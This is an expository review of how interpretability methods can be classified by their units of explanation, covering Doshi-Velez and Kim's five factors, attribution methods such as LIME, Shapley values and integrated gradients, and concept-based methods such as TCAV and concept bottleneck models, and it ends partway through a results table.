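# Classifying interpretability methods by their units of explanation, how the units combine and interact, and how uncertainty is shown

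## Five questions for classifying explanations

Interpretability is the field of machine learning in which researchers try to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Explainable AI, or XAI, is another common name for much the same work. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in a photograph, a loan application or a passage of text and returns a label, a score or more text. Neural networks compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can't find out why a network turned down a particular loan by reading through them. An interpretability method gives that person something shorter to read.

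A unit of explanation is the smallest item that an explanation refers to. To explain a decision about a photograph, one method points to pixels, another to properties such as "striped", and another to a similar photograph. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) proposed describing methods by what form their units take, how many there are, how they are organised, how they interact, and how the explanation conveys uncertainty.

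Doshi-Velez and Kim think that some systems don't need explaining. People let machines sort postal codes without asking for reasons, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They think the need for explanation arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, a problem they call incompleteness. A hospital may want a "fair" classifier without being able to list every form of unfairness, and no engineer can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and calculate with it, but nobody can do the same for a requirement that is missing from the specification. An explanation gives people a chance to notice the gap.

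### What an interpretability method produces

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes three things that people conflate in everyday language: the thing to be explained (usually a model or one of its decisions), the procedure for explaining it, and the output of that procedure. When an image network labels a photograph, the label is the thing to be explained. Grad-CAM, an algorithm that uses gradients inside the network to find influential regions, is the procedure, and the coloured heatmap it lays over the photograph is the output. Most writers call the output the explanation.

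Distinguishing the three matters when an output looks odd. Suppose the heatmap for a bird photograph highlights the sky. The network may rely on the sky, which would be a defect of the network, or it may rely on the bird while the procedure misrepresents this. A viewer who has only the heatmap cannot tell which. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more trustworthy, since a flawed procedure can produce a plausible picture of a flawed network. Both cases concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that faithfulness and plausibility to human viewers do not necessarily go together.

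Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the rejection of one loan application. A global explanation describes patterns that hold for the model in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of the key features governing galaxy formation. They expected global explanations to matter more for science and for detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a decision to the person it affects. The boundary is not sharp, because an analyst can look for patterns among local explanations collected across a whole dataset.

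Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some are built into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts a list of human-named properties and then computes the final label from that list, so the list is part of the calculation. Other explanations, called post hoc, come from a separate procedure run on a model after training. LIME, one of the best-known post hoc methods, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. It reports the small model's coefficients as the importance of each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column. The small model approximates the large one near that single input, and the approximation can be poor.

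### The table of tasks and methods

In 2017, researchers argued that their systems were interpretable in roughly two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others assumed that a certain class of models was interpretable, such as linear models with few terms or short lists of rules, and competed to build the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches were reasonable to a point, because the explanations looked sensible to human readers, but neither allowed comparison across classes. They asked, for example, how to compare a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes.

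"Sparse" here means using few units. One model might predict a disease from five columns of a patient's record, and another by comparing the patient with five stored patients. Both use five units, so they are equally sparse, but that doesn't determine which is easier to use. Each stored patient is a prototype, an example that stands for a group of cases, and includes an entire record with perhaps two hundred entries. A doctor might find that overwhelming, or she might recognize a familiar kind of patient at a glance and find the five isolated columns harder to use.

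Their answer was to let data decide which properties of an explanation matter. They imagined a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well people did the task with the help of that method. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under thirty in the United States. Given enough entries, an analyst could apply matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from film recommendation. It assigns to each task *i* a short list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>* and to each method *j* a list *v<sub>j</sub>* of the same length, and adjusts both until their product approximates the table:

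*M<sub>ij</sub>* ≈ *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*

Each position in the lists is a hidden dimension. If just six dimensions were enough to describe a table of hundreds of tasks and methods, those six might be the properties that determine how useful an explanation is, and the product *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>* would predict how well a method should serve a task nobody had tried it on. The dimensions have no names, so a researcher would still have to guess what each one represents and check the guess.

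The paper describes this table but doesn't fill it in, because every entry requires an experiment with real users in a real application, often with doctors or lawyers whose time is expensive. Instead, it hypothesizes what the hidden dimensions are in two lists, one for tasks and one for methods, and marks both as non-exhaustive. The task list contains the choice between global and local explanation, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, the time available to the user, and the user's expertise. The method list contains the five factors. The paper reports no experiment on any item in either list, but it proposes testing them cheaply, in simplified tasks with lay participants. In a simulation task, for example, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output.

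### The five factors

The first question is what form the units take. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention raw input features, prototypes, and derived features that have a meaning for the user, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases or "chair" for a collection of pixels. They do not mention units inside a neural network. These have since become prominent enough that *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on designing explanations for language systems, distinguishes methods that identify influential parts of the input from methods that uncover internal features, representations or circuits.

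The number of units is hard to interpret because some units contain much more information than others. An explanation that uses five patients as prototypes contains much more than one that uses five columns as features. "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" asks whether people can handle prototypes and features in similar quantities.

Composition is how the units are arranged. Sixty conditions in a flat list are harder to follow than the same sixty in a hierarchy where only one branch applies to the case at hand. The paper suggests that rules and hierarchies limit what a person has to process at one time. An explanation may also define a new unit from raw ones. For example, it might define "high debt" from three columns of a loan application, then state its rules in terms of "high debt".

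Interactions concern how units jointly produce an output. In a linear model, each unit contributes separately and the contributions add up. Suppose instead that one symptom alone raises a risk score by 2 points, a second alone raises it by 3, and the two together raise it by 9. The extra 4 points are the interaction, which a list of separate effects would omit. Monotonicity is a weaker requirement than linearity. A credit model is monotone in income if a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score, though the size of the increase may vary from case to case. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether it matters to people that units combine in linear or monotone ways, and whether people find some functions more natural than others.

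The paper includes two short questions on the fifth factor, uncertainty and stochasticity: how well people understand measures of uncertainty, and how far they understand randomness. The wording doesn't specify what is uncertain, which may be the model's prediction or the explanation itself. For example, LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run gives somewhat different coefficients. A user could face either kind of uncertainty without the other.

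The factors depend on one another. The form of the units affects how many are too many. Defining a new unit shortens the rules that use it but adds a definition to read.

### Chunks, and two meanings of the term

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a basic unit of explanation a "cognitive chunk". The word "chunk" comes from the psychology of memory, where George Miller used it in 1956 for a familiar group of items that a person treats as one. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, illustrate the idea with the string CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine separate letters. A reader who knows the American agencies sees CIA, FBI and NSA, and has three things to remember.

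Miller presented evidence that short-term memory is limited far more by the number of items than by the information in them. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which carry roughly 23 bits of information. A randomly chosen word carries about 10 bits, so people would manage only two or three words if information were the limit, but they managed about five. A person can therefore hold more information by packing more into each item. Miller described how a colleague, Sidney Smith, practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat back about forty binary digits, compared with the usual nine. Volunteers who had studied the same scheme for five or ten minutes improved less than their memory for the translated numbers would have predicted. Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses the next group while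 working out the last.

Both parts of that finding apply to explanations. A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders (an example from the 2017 paper) can take in a rule about developmental disorders as one item. A reader seeing a term and its definition for the first time is more like Smith's volunteers.

The experiments that followed the 2017 paper gave "cognitive chunk" a narrower meaning, although Doshi-Velez and Kim were among their authors. Narayanan and colleagues showed participants rules about the tastes of imaginary aliens. One rule defined an alien as "windy" if it was "checking the news" or "coughing", and later rules referred to "windy". In these experiments, "windy" counts as a cognitive chunk but "coughing" does not. The researchers compared inventing such a concept to naming a node in a neural network. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability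 of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept the narrower meaning but distinguished explicit chunks, which have a name like "windy", from implicit chunks, where the same combination of conditions is written out in full wherever it occurs.

The change in the meaning of "chunk" affects what the experiments can test. An explanation with one definition and six further conditions contains many chunks in the 2017 sense but only one in the later sense. The 2017 list also gives defining a new unit from raw ones as an example of composition, so an experiment that varies the number of newly defined concepts tests the effect of composition at least as much as the effect of the number of units.

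### One photograph in four kinds of unit

The same prediction can be explained very differently depending on the choice of unit. Suppose a network labels a photograph "northern cardinal", a red bird with a pointed crest. An explanation in pixels is a heatmap that is brightest around the head, because those pixels raised the score for "cardinal" most. An explanation in concepts lists properties people already have names for, such as "red plumage" and "crest", with the contribution of each. An explanation by prototype shows a photograph of another cardinal from the training data that the new image closely resembles. An explanation in internal features identifies a pattern of activity inside the network, perhaps one that appears whenever a crest is visible, and shows how it affects the score. Researchers now often search for such patterns with small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

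All four explanations could be accurate at once, but each leaves something out. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) point out in *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for images, that a heatmap does not show whether the network has detected "bird beak" or "bright area", since both would highlight the same pixels. Likewise, the resemblance to a stored photograph might lie in the crest, the colour or the snow in the background. The list of concepts contains only properties that somebody thought to include. A pattern of internal activity has no label, so a person has to work out what it responds to.

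### The usual classification

Most surveys sort explanation methods differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a typical version with four headings:

- scope, meaning local or global;
- model dependence, meaning whether a method works only for certain kinds of model or for any;
- explanation type, such as feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples or concepts;
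- timing, meaning whether the explanation arises within the model's own process or afterwards.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses three of these headings, which it calls scope, type and stage, and treats them as independent. Its "type" is model dependence, meaning whether a method uses gradients, activations or other internals (model-specific) or needs only inputs and outputs (model-agnostic).

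These headings help people choose a tool. An auditor without access to a network's internals can rule out every model-specific method, which the five factors of 2017 would not let her do. The headings help much less in judging whether a person can use the result. If LIME is run twice on the same rejected loan, reporting five columns of the application the first time and sixty the second, both results are local, model-agnostic, post hoc feature importances. They differ only in the number of units, and the usual classification has no heading for that.

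Explanation type comes closest to the form of the units, but it mixes several things. "Concepts" and "examples" are kinds of unit. "Rules" are a way of combining units, which can be raw columns or concepts. A counterfactual is an answer to the question of what would have to change for the output to be different, and it can refer to pixels, columns or concepts. The 2017 factors separate the form of the units from their composition, so a rule about concepts and a rule about raw columns have the same composition but different forms.

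No classification scheme is generally accepted. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) draws on more than seventy earlier surveys, merges their synonyms and arranges the result by the steps of building an explanation system. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares the approaches behind existing classifications and argues that relying on any one of them may not be enough. It proposes three remedies: a combined taxonomy, a database of methods, and a decision tree for choosing among methods.

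### The same rule from two sources

A more recent scheme, *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, 2026), records where each part of an explanation came from. It breaks a method into operations and assigns each operation one of five roles. Data interpretation establishes what the inputs mean. Model interpretation reads off a mechanism the model actually uses, and output interpretation records what the model returned. Post-hoc analysis covers any additional procedure, such as fitting an imitation of the model. Aggregation selects findings and words them for a particular audience, without adding claims. The framework also records each claim's source, assumptions and limitations.

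The value of such a record is clearest for rules. Two banks might both tell a customer, "We reject applications when debt exceeds half of yearly income." The first bank decides by a short list of rules that includes this one. The second uses a neural network, and the sentence comes from a decision tree that an analyst fitted to the network's past outputs. The rule is the reason for the first bank's rejection, but at the second it summarises a pattern in the network's behaviour. The network may accept some applicants whose debts exceed the limit, and it may have rejected this customer for another reason. Zhong assigns the first bank's rule to model interpretation and the second's to post-hoc analysis.

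The five factors cannot distinguish the two banks because both rules contain the same two columns, combined in the same way, with no uncertainty shown. An explanation can therefore score well on every factor and still be unfaithful, so a study of how easily people follow a rule does not show whether the model follows it too.

The usual label for timing separates them into built-in and post hoc, but it works less well for methods that combine both. CBM-zero, one of Zhong's test cases, constructs a mapping that converts an existing network into a model whose predictions pass through concepts. Zhong counts constructing the mapping as post-hoc analysis of the original network, but counts reading the concepts in the converted model as model interpretation. Whether the concepts are built in therefore depends on which of the two models is meant. Zhong coded this and two other hand-picked methods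 without a second coder to check the assignments and without a user study, so we don't know whether other researchers would assign the roles the same way.

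## The view that explanations should use the model's own inputs

The simplest unit of explanation is the model's own input. The inputs are pixels for a photograph, table columns for a loan application, and tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, for text. An attribution method assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to the output, and a person reads the numbers as a ranked list or a heatmap.

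Explaining a model through its pixels, tokens or columns doesn't require anyone to draw up a list of concepts first. Every model has inputs, so an analyst can apply the same method to a neural network and a decision forest and compare the results. A bank and a rejected customer can both check the income and debt entered on a form, but they might disagree about what "financially stable" means. Some methods also credit each input with part of the output, and these credits add up exactly to the whole.

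Many attribution methods are based on removing an input and measuring how much the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that simulate removal. It defends the approach as an application of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has the suspected cause with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many inputs at once in random combinations. For a photograph that a network labels "northern cardinal", it works as follows:

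1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Suppose there are fifty.
2. LIME makes thousands of copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of superpixels in each.
3. The network scores every copy for "cardinal".
4. Each copy receives a weight. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more.
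5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, using no more than a fixed number *K* of them.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible in it, *f* is the network, and the weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For text, words take the place of superpixels. Sampling error in the coefficients is one source of the uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

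Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The classifiers were simple, so the result does not guarantee the same accuracy for a large network.

Another of their examples supports using raw inputs. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. A list of religious concepts drawn up in advance would probably have left this word out.

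### The Shapley value

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the network's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which credits would. They considered every method whose explanation is a starting value plus one number for each unit present, a class that includes LIME, and required three properties. The credits and the starting value must sum to the output (local accuracy). A unit that is absent must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a unit adds at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall (consistency). Only one set of credits has all three, and it is the Shapley value, which game theorists had devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the members of a group:

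*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *M* is the number of units, the sum runs over every set *S* of units that does not contain unit *i*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the units in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change in output when unit *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is their average over all the orders in which the units could be added.

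A loan model with two inputs shows how this works.

| Inputs known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
| Debt only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 |

If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7, and debt then lowers it to 0.6. If debt comes first, it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and income then raises it to 0.6. Income adds 0.2 and debt subtracts 0.1 in both orders, so their credits are +0.2 and −0.1. Adding these to the starting value of 0.5 gives the final score of 0.6.

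The averaging matters when the order makes a difference. Suppose the score with both inputs were 0.7. Debt would then subtract 0.1 if it came first and nothing if it came after income, so its credit would be −0.05, and income's would be +0.25. These credits still add up to the right total, but they no longer show that debt has no effect once income is known. Measures called interaction indices are meant to capture this kind of dependence.

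Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every combination of units. Twenty columns have about a million combinations, and fifty superpixels have about 10<sup>15</sup>. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if the analyst drops the limit on the explanation's length and changes the weights. LIME's own weights favour only copies that resemble the original input. With the new weights and ten units, a copy with one or nine visible units gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five gets about 0.0014. This version of the regression, called Kernel SHAP, can estimate the values from a sample of the combinations.

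### Integrated gradients

When the model is a neural network, an analyst can use gradients instead of removing inputs one set at a time. A gradient is the slope of the output as an input changes slightly. The slope at the input's current value can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* would get no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

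Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, averaging the slope along the way:

*IG<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x<sub>i</sub>* d*α*

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope, ½, multiplied by the distance, 2, gives a credit of 1. The credits always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are usually enough, which makes the method practical for images with many thousands of pixels.

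Two methods can divide credit differently even when each method's credits add up to the change in output. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, because the output equals that input at every point on the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives ½ to each, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claims with four different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

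The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical credits despite having different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to the network's architecture, which prevented it from combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Choosing what counts as an input

The loan model has two obvious units, but the units of an image or a text are less obvious. LIME uses superpixels because greying out a single pixel barely changes a photograph, and a segmentation algorithm sets their boundaries. Superpixels can't explain some behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which responds to the tint of the whole image rather than to which patches are visible.

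Tokens are also a choice, made by the designers of the model's vocabulary. *DePass* (2025), which attributes outputs by decomposing a language model's calculation, scores "Catal" at 6.16 and "onia" at 1.27 in the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of". An analyst can combine these into a score for the word. With Shapley values, however, the parts' credits may not add up to the credit of the whole, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if "Catal", "onia" and "continent" are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each token gets ⅓, so "Catalonia" gets ⅔, but if the analyst treats "Catalonia" as one unit from the start, it gets ½.

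Finer units also make the explanation harder to recover. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each altered copy of the input as a query to the model, whose output carries a limited amount of information. Finding which *k* of *d* units matter takes log<sub>2</sub>(*d* choose *k*) bits, which is about 21 bits for five out of fifty superpixels and about 38 for five out of five hundred. They prove that if the task requires more bits per query than the outputs can carry, the probability of identifying the right set falls towards zero as the problem grows, whatever the method of analysis. An analyst limited to a fixed number of queries therefore cannot keep refining the units and still reliably identify the ones that matter.

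### Choosing what replaces a missing input

Most models need a value for every input, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, so removing an input means replacing its value with something else. The loan table above doesn't show this step. To score an applicant from income alone, the bank still has to give the model a value for debt. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over possible debts, which the bank could take from all its customers or only from those with a similar income. If high earners tend to have large mortgages, the two averages differ, and so do the credits. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies only after the analyst has chosen the units and how to replace them.

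A fixed baseline is simpler, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that the value chosen to stand for "missing" is also one that a real input could have. For example, with a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to a pure black pixel in the feathers around a northern cardinal's bill, even if the network depends on it, because *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>* is zero. The same problem arises with tabular data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares two equivalent models that code gender differently. With an all-zeros baseline, they get different credits because zero means something different in each. Using the average as the baseline removes that discrepancy, but the paper notes that a neutral baseline may not exist.

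Altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the model's training data. A photograph with half its patches greyed out doesn't look like an ordinary photograph, and the score may drop for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by making removal part of training. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the credits predict the effect of the alterations and the model has trained on such altered inputs, which for a language model means text with masked tokens. This is a good solution for new models, but it gives up part of the original advantage, since an auditor who receives a finished model can't change its training.

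These choices help explain why methods disagree even on tables, where the columns have clear names. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays side by side the results of two ways of calculating Shapley values, LIME, and rules extracted from the model, all for one decision forest trained on German credit data. The attributions and the rules sometimes disagreed about what mattered. Three specialists who tried the display found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction.

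### Patches and tokens

Even when an explanation credits the right unit, a person still has to work out what about that unit mattered. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this is manageable for images and hopeless for language. In their image example, a patch that shows a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, or because it is an ear, and these readings are few and closely related. Their language example is the token "Socrates" in "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." The model might be responding to the particular name, to its being a name at all, to its place as the subject of a premise, to its part in a familiar pattern of reasoning, or to the capital letter. A single credit for "Socrates" does not distinguish between these. Zhang and Wang conclude that different concepts need different units, and look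 for such units inside the network.

They offer the comparison as intuition and do not test it with readers. The difference between image and text may also be smaller than they suggest. A network that recognises a dog's ear by its texture rather than its shape may not recognise a dog in a drawing, and a heatmap can't show which of the two it uses. In some text tasks, tokens have narrow roles. For example, a high credit for "terrible" in a film review needs little interpretation. The argument is weakest for tables, where a column such as "income" already names one property.

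A defender of tokens can also separate some of a token's roles by choosing different replacements. Replacing "Socrates" with "Plato" throughout shows whether the particular name matters, and replacing it with "socrates" shows whether the capital letter does. But the analyst must think of each role before testing it, just as someone who explains with concepts must think of each concept.

### What people learn from heatmaps

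Early evidence that heatmaps help people came from a study of a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky stood in snow, so it learned to call anything in snow a wolf. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and asked whether they trusted it and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the same images with LIME's highlighted patches and asked again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No control group saw the images twice without highlights, so a second look may account for part of the change. Snow is also an easy case for a heatmap, because it lies in a different part of the picture from the animal.

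A later experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) added the comparison groups. Its 242 participants studied five husky and wolf photographs with the classifier's predictions, then had to predict its output for seven new ones. While studying the photographs, one group saw heatmaps, another saw no explanation, and a control group saw maps of whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture, regardless of the classifier. The control maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's output than having no explanation did, so a map that is plausible but not faithful to the classifier can do harm.

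Other studies set easier tasks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they inspired trust. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people each looked at 31 heatmaps and chose which object the model was focusing on. Ratings measure approval, and naming the highlighted object shows that a map is legible, but neither shows that a person could predict what the model would do with a new picture.

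### Attribution for language models

A classifier returns one score, which can be divided among its inputs, but a language model returns a long text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the resulting choices of output and units. The output to explain could be the score of one token, the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct. The units could be tokens, phrases, sentences, documents or the instructions that precede a conversation. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

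In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took failures on four standard benchmarks, found the first wrong token in each, and asked why the model preferred it to a better one. They divided the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input tokens. A failure counted as a clean case only if substituting the better token put the model back on the right track. The share of failures that qualified was 17.0% on agent tasks, 40.7% in mathematics, and about 20% in coding and in following instructions. Attribution gave useful clues in some of the clean cases but not all. The models had fewer than eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

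Other recent papers report improvements in attribution methods. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, judged by how removing highly credited tokens changed the output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes credit back through the sentences a model writes while reasoning. In all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, it did better than attribution that skips those sentences, by 11% on average.

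*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that in faithfulness tests where a token's credit sets its chance of being kept, a method can score better just by giving higher credits overall, because more of the text is kept. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that some attribution methods systematically favour certain positions in the text or certain tokens, such as commas and full stops.

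Defenders of input units can reply that the freedom to choose a unit is an advantage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines attribution over whatever stretches of the input the analyst selects, so the unit can fit the question. A lawyer may want to know which document an answer came from, while someone checking a date needs a smaller unit. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *TokenShapley* 11 to 23% better accuracy than earlier methods at tracing individual items such as numbers, years and names to their source.

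However, no choice of input unit covers what a model learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) finds that removing the sentences that seem to support an answer has a limited effect, because the model can produce plausible text from memory. A small change after removing a sentence may therefore mean that the model did not use it, or that the model used it but could have produced a similar answer without it. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", attribution can credit "capital" and "France" for prompting the answer, but the input does not contain the fact that Paris is the capital.

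## The view that explanations should use concepts people already have

Heatmaps leave the viewer to work out which property of a highlighted patch mattered. Supporters of concept-based methods think an explanation should name that property in words people already use, such as "striped" or "narrow joint space".

The best argument for using concepts people already have is that an explanation needs a vocabulary shared by the person and the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because anyone who wants to check, correct or predict a model has to exchange information with it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis. She may want to know whether the model classified the space between the bones as too narrow, and whether its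 grade would change if she told it about a bone spur. She can't ask these questions in terms of pixels. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade themselves, so she can compare the model's reasons with her own.

### Testing a trained network for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat the problem as one of translation. A network's state is a long list of activations, the numbers its units compute for an input, while people think in properties. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), looks for a direction among the activations that corresponds to a concept. To find out whether stripes matter when a network labels photographs "zebra", an analyst does the following:

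1. She collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept can be enough.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. She fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
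4. For each zebra photograph *x*, she calculates how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move slightly along *v*.
5. She reports the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive.

The number in step 4 is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* is the function the rest of the network uses to compute the "zebra" score from them, and ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then the sensitivity is *S* = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so the photograph counts as positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8. A photograph with a sensitivity of 0.001 would count as much as this one, so the score measures how consistently a concept raises the output, not how strongly.

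Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed a misleading direction for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras.

TCAV doesn't require retraining the network, and the concepts need not be among the network's labels. In two widely used image classifiers, it showed that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks on gender categories.

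Kim and colleagues also tested the method where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people recruited online tried to judge the same thing from heatmaps and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. But the participants did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with them.

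The meaning of a concept vector depends on the examples used to define it. When researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the examples wore suits and ties.

A network that grades diabetic eye disease often mistook level 1 for level 2. TCAV showed that, for level 1, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and gave her no way to change it.

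### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* predicts concepts from the input *x* and *f* predicts the label from those concepts alone. A person can therefore correct a mistaken concept before the model predicts the label. Koh and colleagues built such models for 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and for 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

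They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, *f* learns from the concepts that *g* predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the label error plus *λ* times the concept error. The table compares the three methods with a network trained without concepts.

| Training | Knee grade, from 0 to 3 (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
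|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

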